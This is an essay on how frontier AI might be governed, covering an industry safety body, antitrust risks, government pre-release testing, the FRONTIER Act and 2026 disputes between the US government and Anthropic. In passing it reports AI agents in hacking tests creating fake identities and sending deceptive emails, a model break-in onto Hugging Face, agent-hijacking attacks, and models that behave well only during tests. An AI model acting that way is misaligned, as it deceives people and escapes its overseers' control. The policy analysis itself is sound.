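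Even with all this support, INPO misses problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the commission had noticed it.

### Why nuclear plants did better than chemical plants

Inspection and consequences explain most of the difference. INPO sent inspectors into nuclear plants, and a company that ignored a bad grade risked higher insurance premiums and closure. Chemical companies graded themselves and risked very little if they ignored their pledge.

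The labs can supply the first of these. METR's role inside Anthropic already resembles an INPO inspection, and the Authority could ask every member to accept something similar. The labs can't supply the second as easily, because no federal agency licenses frontier models. Insurers can't fully replace such an agency, at least for the worst disasters.

State law could substitute for federal backing. If Illinois required its annual audits to be done by auditors the Authority had qualified, a lab that refused to deal with them would be breaking the law, and the Authority would have a state regulator's support. Illinois would first want to know who controls the Authority, which is a good reason for the labs to give it an independent board.

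Rees's title refers to another advantage that is harder to copy. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear company knew that one more accident anywhere might end the industry, so each had a strong interest in how the others behaved. Most were also local monopolies at the time and lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. AI labs compete for the same customers and researchers. The June export controls applied to Anthropic's models, and California has sued only OpenAI over the summer's break-ins, so one lab's trouble can help its rivals. A disaster big enough to threaten all the labs would change this, but a standards body is meant to act before one happens.

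INPO's inspectors could also count unplanned shutdowns and compare plants. Nobody has a similar count for loss of control, so an AI body would have to grade labs partly on arguments. A lab could therefore dispute a bad grade more easily than a plant could.

### The charge of a cartel

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to banks, telecoms firms and defence ministries, attacked the idea on 13 September. *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, by Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the big labs' plan "a cartel by any other name". Gomez objects to a few dominant companies both writing everyone's safety rules and deciding how fast the technology should advance.

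Gomez's main precedent is the bond-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three of them without publishing any criteria for how a fourth could qualify. It admitted several others over the next twenty-five years, but mergers brought the number back to three. Those three went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Despite the later admissions, Gomez is right that there was a barrier to entry and that outsiders couldn't tell how to qualify.

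Hassabis's plan partly answers this by exempting models below the frontier. Cohere might never have to submit anything, while Google would. In that sense, official frontier status is a burden, whereas the rating agencies' official status brought them customers. But Axios quotes Hassabis calling frontier status "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". If a bank's lawyers insisted on models that had passed the body's tests, an exempt company could lose business to the companies that helped write those tests.

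Shared thresholds can also favour the firms that set them, as aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues. For example, the biggest labs use filters that block dangerous questions about biology. If a standard required such a filter, those labs would meet it, but a competitor that had instead removed the dangerous material from its training data would fail, even if its model was just as safe. The body could avoid this by limiting how much help a model may give a novice and letting each developer decide how to meet that limit. It could also publish its criteria and let rejected developers appeal to someone outside the industry.

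Gomez has a commercial interest in this dispute, as do the labs. The charge is still worth considering, because a smaller competitor is often the first to notice a rule that shuts it out.

### Antitrust law

The labs' lawyers have a related worry about antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But some kinds, such as price fixing and sometimes agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means that courts don't consider justifications for them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a US law firm, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output. If the court found that the agreement had no other purpose, the labs probably couldn't defend it on safety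 grounds.

An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that competitors can't justify an agreement by saying that competition itself is unsafe, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Most of what SAFA would do carries much less legal risk. Labs can agree on a format for incident reports, or on what an auditor should know, without deciding together when anyone releases a model. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. A rule that is both a safety standard and a delay would be harder to judge, such as an agreement that no model may launch until it has passed a two-month test.

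Four subscribers to AI services have already sued over an AI slowdown. Their complaint of 18 September alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division made an illegal deal that would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs rely on public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay on the same day does not clearly amount to one.

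AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as broad, while Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that even a limited waiver would entrench the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

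Officials of both parties doubt that the labs need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern and mentioned a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. That statement would be a good model for incident reports, but it doesn't cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

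The labs have some reason to complain, because the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when aicentral wrote about the gap. But a lab can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. If SAFA's founders submitted their rules, they would learn whether the department objected and would have less need for an exemption.

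Brokers also have a legal advantage. Fixing commissions would normally be a plain antitrust violation, but in 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix their members' commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. Government supervision would therefore give an AI body's penalties force and make it safer for members to agree on a delay. Without that supervision, SAFA can do the checking fairly safely but would run a serious legal risk if it tried to decide when its members release their models.

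### Developers outside the body

李 reports that the Authority's first round of assessments would probably not include Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some people in the industry fear that open developers will have little influence over standards they may later have to meet.

Another old case shows why open-source developers might worry. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a private standards association was about to approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law. Hassabis's plan would give open-source developers seats on the board, which is a start, but an independent majority would protect them better than one or two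 votes of their own.

Leaving open developers out of the tests is also a mistake. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a check before release is most valuable for their models. Open developers will find a test of safeguards harder to pass, because a user with the weights can remove the safeguards. They may call this unfair, but if the model is dangerous without its safeguards, the test has measured a real risk.

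SAFA might have to restrict open models, which would be politically difficult because two of its three founders have publicly committed to them. According to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, Huang organised an open letter in favour of open models, and most of the big AI companies signed it, including OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic the one major exception.

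Meta's absence is a bigger problem for a voluntary body than for a compulsory one. Zuckerberg opposes any industry-wide authority, and Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks that tech executives are too competitive to sustain one. If members delay their releases and Meta doesn't, Meta gains customers, and each member has a reason to leave. The body can survive this if it limits itself to standards that are easy to adopt, such as a common form for incident reports. Zuckerberg has accepted outside audits under the Accord, so he might also accept common qualifications for auditors as long as nobody asks him to coordinate releases.

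Chinese labs are further out of reach. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, but doesn't explain how an American body would make DeepSeek or Zhipu submit theirs. A compulsory scheme could bar American cloud companies from hosting an untested model, which would affect most business customers, but it couldn't stop a hacker from downloading the weights. This serious limit doesn't justify leaving American labs unchecked, since the prototype that got into Hugging Face was American.

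Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, thinks international standards can work if breaking them has serious consequences. One of his examples in TechCentral is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as risky, so even a government that dislikes the rules has a reason to follow them. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," Wheeler said. An AI body could publish a similar list of untested models, but the money-laundering list is effective because national regulators punish banks that ignore it.

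## Should governments decide, or reviewers they license?

British and American officials already test some frontier models before release. Neither country's testing body can stop a launch, yet in June 2026 another part of the US government got two models taken offline within hours. The main reform proposals would let an official block a model based on evidence from independent testers.

### What government testers do now

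Britain founded the body that became UK AISI in November 2023. The American institute now called CAISI signed its first agreements with labs in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and OpenAI's o1 in December. They measured the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past Claude's safeguards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

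Governments can test for some dangers that private reviewers can't. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's answer about building a nuclear weapon is correct, because the correct answers are secret. The US nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for this reason.

CAISI has also found ordinary security flaws. In 2025 it found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over that computer and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

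The lab learns the findings first. The institutes have published reports on some models, and labs summarise other tests in their system cards, but the public has no right to see the rest. Both institutes also need the labs' consent to test models. Anthropic broke no law in September 2026 when it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. If UK AISI or CAISI concluded that a model was dangerous, it could warn the lab and its own government, but it couldn't delay the launch.

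### The 30-day scheme

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a process for reviewing frontier models, and on 4 August they presented it to the biggest companies at the White House. The companies agreed to the process, but the administration doesn't plan to publish it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

Most of what is known comes from people familiar with the briefing. The scheme reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, though a source told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count. A lab may hand over a nearly finished version of such a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it. They keep it in a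 high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the lab's own employees may have only limited use of it during the review.

That last provision could matter a lot, but a lab that submits a nearly finished model has probably been using it for weeks already.

The June order allows the government to classify the process for deciding which models are covered. Hassabis also wanted secret tests, and the government has an extra reason for them, because other countries could use a list of hacking challenges to learn what the NSA worries about. Hiding which models the scheme covers, or who sees the results, is much harder to justify. The government also hasn't named the "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it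 doesn't work."

Smaller labs object on commercial grounds. Only a handful of companies took part in the discussions, and the scheme appears to leave out models with downloadable weights. These models avoid the review, but customers may prefer closed models they regard as government-approved. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

On paper, nobody can block a release under the scheme, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". A lab that had seen officials shut off a competitor's models two months earlier might well hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

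### Dario Amodei's two plans

In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that made labs disclose their safety procedures. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models more like aircraft.

Under Amodei's proposal, any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a federal agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

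He also said he hadn't asked for this earlier because legislators who write detailed rules before they understand a danger can easily pick the wrong ones. Anthropic had this problem with its own scaling policy. Under a fixed list of requirements, the company could put nearly all of its compliance effort into things that turned out to matter little and miss some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy in a month, but Congress might take years to correct a bad law.

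The June plan had a gap, because the government could act only against a model that a lab released. Amodei's November essay closes it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out five principles:

- Labs assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
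- A government body, or a third party it licenses, tests models and audits labs. The authorities can halt a release, internal use or training through a defined procedure.
- Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
- A lab waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop training or deployment if safeguards haven't kept up with a model's abilities.

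The waiting period is the newest idea. If each model helps to build a better one, people may have less and less time to study a model before its successor replaces it. The wait that Amodei wants in law would give them at least two months. The lab could still use its previous model for research in the meantime, so the rule would slow this cycle without stopping it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for security and safety research.

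Amodei would keep existing liability law, so a lab that passed every test could still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. He would also let states set stricter rules. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants a law because a single company could endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the premise that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks small. If he is right, a 90-day wait would only postpone a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe. But the regulator could extend the wait, while a lab facing competitors would be unlikely to hold back for long on its own.

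### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, who would set minimum requirements for labs' safety frameworks and license private reviewers called independent verification organisations.

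The duties increase with a company's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must follow its own framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

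The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the verifier much better terms than most reviewers have now. The verifier can see unredacted records and talk to staff, and its work covers models that the lab uses only internally. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, so the lab can't soften the findings first. The lab then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether the planned fixes are enough. The public gets a high-level summary.

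The verifier's standard is less satisfactory. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This improves on a company's private calculation because it counts harm to everyone. But suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion and an expected $6 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $100 million would reduce the harm to $1 billion. The model passes without the safeguard, because its benefits already exceed its expected harm. A better rule would also require any safeguard that prevents much more harm than it costs.

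The rule also requires a private firm to weigh faster drug discovery against a chance of mass death, which is a political judgement. Two honest verifiers with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions. The Under Secretary could narrow the disagreement through regulations, for instance by setting a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of disaster.

The verifier can't block a model itself, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary needs new findings to renew it. The lab can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost the lab $10 million a day.

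The bar for an emergency order is high. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A lab would have to report a loss of control like the Hugging Face break-in to the government within 72 hours, but the incident probably wouldn't justify an order by itself. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on a discussion forum, points out that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make labs fix weaknesses earlier.

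Trahan outlined revisions to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports, which is one of its most disputed features. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in force, but Trahan had not released the full text as of late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

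An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company supports the bill's third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole bill (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

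The proposals divide the work as follows:

| Proposal | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | Who can block, and what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day scheme | The administration, in unpublished criteria | Officials from several agencies | Nobody |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Congress and a regulator, for four dangers | A federal agency or authorised private testers | The government: release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Congress and a regulator | The same, plus embedded evaluators | The government: release, internal use and training |
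| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Congress and the Commerce Department | Licensed private verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency: release, internal use and development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Congress and Homeland Security | Companies report incidents | Homeland Security: operation of systems on the market |

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

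Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is probably achievable. Overriding a veto by President Trump would be much harder, since it would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

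### Reviewers who answer for outcomes

The idea of licensed private reviewers is older than the bill. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper or more effective methods.

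Hadfield and Clark argue mainly that governments can't hire enough experts or rewrite their rules fast enough. A private regulator could replace an obsolete test within a week. The government would still make the political decision about how much risk to accept, and would supervise a few regulators instead of every detail of every model.

Competition could also make the regulators lenient, because a lab would prefer one that approves its models quickly. Bond-rating agencies had a similar incentive. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients do too much harm.

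Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a proper fix that the lab ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to report every weakness they find. But labs choose their own verifiers, and they may avoid those known for reporting many problems.

Judging reviewers by outcomes is easiest when bad outcomes are common. Insurers can learn within a year whether a burglar alarm works. But if a verifier wrongly approved a model with a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. The government therefore has to look at more frequent events, such as small escapes and failed safeguards, and repeat some of the verifier's tests. The bill allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment for this purpose.

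California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, was an earlier version of this idea. It would originally have given a developer certified by a licensed body a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That could persuade labs to volunteer for review, but it would also leave victims with less recourse if the reviewer made a mistake. Amodei's plan doesn't need this incentive because it makes review compulsory.

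### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a natural model for AI regulation because its safety record is so good. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves some of its checking to others, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail.

The FAA had authorised a group of Boeing employees to examine designs and test results and decide on its behalf whether they met federal rules. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. The arrangement meant that the FAA did not have to match Boeing's engineering staff.

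The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development the company made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials who had assessed the weaker version didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

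After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator. Such a delay could be catastrophic, but none of these employees told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure while acting for the FAA.

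This is a warning about letting a lab's own staff certify its models on the government's behalf. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, which must be independent of the AI industry. But a verifier also depends on what the company tells it, because although it may ask for any record it needs, it can't ask for one it doesn't know exists. Embedded evaluators are more likely to hear about a late change like the one to MCAS, because they work alongside the people making it.

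Better information would not have been enough. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency could have grounded the plane but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded it first, the day after the second crash, and other countries soon followed. An AI regulator could be just as reluctant to stop a company that its government considers a national champion, so it helps if more than one country checks.

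The analogy has other limits. Aircraft engineers must show that a failure that would destroy the plane is extremely improbable, which usually means less than one in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this from the failure rates of parts, but nobody can calculate a comparable number for a model that might deceive its testers. Airliners also stay in service for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. In response to the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does delegated work and prohibited managers from interfering with the people who do it. Lawmakers could copy both rules for AI without waiting for a numerical safety standard like aviation's.

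### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

A regulator that can block a dangerous model can also misuse that power, and two disputes in 2026 made this a practical worry.

The shutdown that Hassabis called a wake-up call began on 12 June, when commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's office issued a directive cutting off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and that officials gave no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, defended the administration the next day and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

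The US government may have had a good reason. Mythos models are unusually good at finding security flaws, and officials may have known something they couldn't reveal. But if Anthropic's account is right, the government stated no finding that the company could challenge in court or address with a fix. Customers in other countries also learned that the US government could, in an afternoon, take away a tool they relied on.

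The proposed safeguards would have helped only partly. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act, but they could still restrict one for another stated reason, such as export control. The Act would give its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose office issued the June directive. The secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers.

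### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The other dispute began over a contract, when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. When they failed to agree in February 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage, and it can shut a company out of defence work.

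The Pentagon's case has merit because in a democracy, elected officials and the law decide how the armed forces operate, and a contractor shouldn't be able to overrule them. Commanders also can't rely on a system if its maker might change or restrict it during an operation. People who object to a few executives deciding how much risk the public should accept have some reason to agree with the Pentagon.

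Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. As Amodei wrote in June, the government can buy data that Americans have shared with companies and analyse it in bulk. AI could infer intimate details of millions of people's lives from that data, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out this use. Anthropic also said the government was punishing it for its public position. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought a different model without declaring the company a security risk.

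Courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

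### Limits on the government's power

In both disputes, the government acted against Anthropic without an AI regulator, using powers that Congress had written for other purposes. Leaving AI unregulated would therefore not protect labs from political pressure, although these disputes are often used as an argument against creating a regulator. A law with narrow grounds for blocking a model, a time limit and a right of appeal could give labs more protection than they have now.

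Courts are the main protection, but they can be slow. Anthropic waited about seven months for the appeals court's ruling on the Pentagon's designation. A lab whose new model is off the market for that long may have lost its lead by the time it wins in court. Time limits help because the government has to justify itself again even if no judge has ruled. However, the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit would still be more than twice as long as the two and a half weeks Fable was offline.

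Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect. If the rule is that no model may raise a novice's success at a dangerous task above a stated level, outsiders can ask why officials blocked one company's model and allowed a similar one. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the limit.

It should also separate the people who test models from those who want to use them. The 30-day scheme instead lets the NSA decide which models it covers. The NSA has its own use for a model that finds unknown security flaws, since it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. It also belongs to the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court. Trahan argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms and come from both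 parties would go further than an office inside the Commerce Department.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks makes a different objection. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where American drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in line, China would win and the rules would protect the biggest companies.

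Delay is a serious problem for any plan that requires approval in advance. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. A mandatory test for AI would need a strict deadline, and the regulator would need enough staff to meet it. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because a lab doesn't need permission to release a model. The verifier works continuously, and the government steps in only in an emergency, but a dangerous model may already be in use by then.

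The Act's heaviest duties would not be much of a barrier to new companies either. A company that has spent $10 billion in three years could pay $50 million a year for verification, which would add about 1.5% to its development costs. A start-up with 20 employees would pay nothing. Capture is more likely to happen through details such as a test that suits the big labs' safeguards, which also worry critics of an industry standards body.

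Capture can also happen when a regulator becomes too close to the companies it oversees. The FAA's deference to Boeing is a better example than anything in AI so far. Large labs could influence officials and verifiers by hiring them and supplying most of their technical information. They could also influence verifiers by being their only customers. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report annually on whether verifiers are still independent of the industry, which is sensible but may document the problem without fixing it. A waiting period before officials and verifiers could take jobs at the labs would do more to prevent capture.

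### What officials know

The most common practical objection to governments deciding is that they don't understand the technology. UK AISI is fairly good evidence against this, since it has hired more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But expertise doesn't prevent mistakes. In hacking tests that went wrong in July, the institute had switched off important safeguards, and agents created fake identities and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers, Nolan reported.

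A government that licenses private reviewers needs fewer experts, but they must be just as skilled. Someone at the Commerce Department would have to judge whether a verifier's proposed methods could detect a model that behaves well only during tests. If nobody there could tell a good method from a bad one, the licence would mean very little. The government would need a strong testing team of its own even if private firms did most of the work. CAISI could fill that role by repeating a sample of the verifiers' tests, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated smoke measurements.

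### Models built abroad

American rules can apply to a foreign lab that sells to American customers, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes companies in foreign commerce. But American officials can't inspect a data centre in Hangzhou.

Governments can at least test such a model without its maker's permission. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. Such warnings help businesses choose a model, but they would be more persuasive abroad if they came from an office outside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports.

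The 30-day scheme excludes open-weight models, including the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry US officials most. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules at home. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion and wants to slow China down so that American labs have time to be careful. According to InfoCom, he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect model weights better against theft.

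Amodei's argument holds only if export controls work. If they keep China a year behind, a 90-day wait uses up a quarter of that lead, but if a Chinese group can steal the weights of the newest American model, there may be no lead at all. The labs' security therefore matters as much to this plan as export policy, and Congress could require American companies to improve it without China's agreement.

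Some dangers would remain even with a comfortable lead, because a slightly older model can still help someone build a weapon or get out of control. The US and Chinese governments have a common interest in limiting these dangers. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A call within the first hour could help the other country contain an escaped agent before it spreads, though neither country could use the hotline to inspect the other's models.
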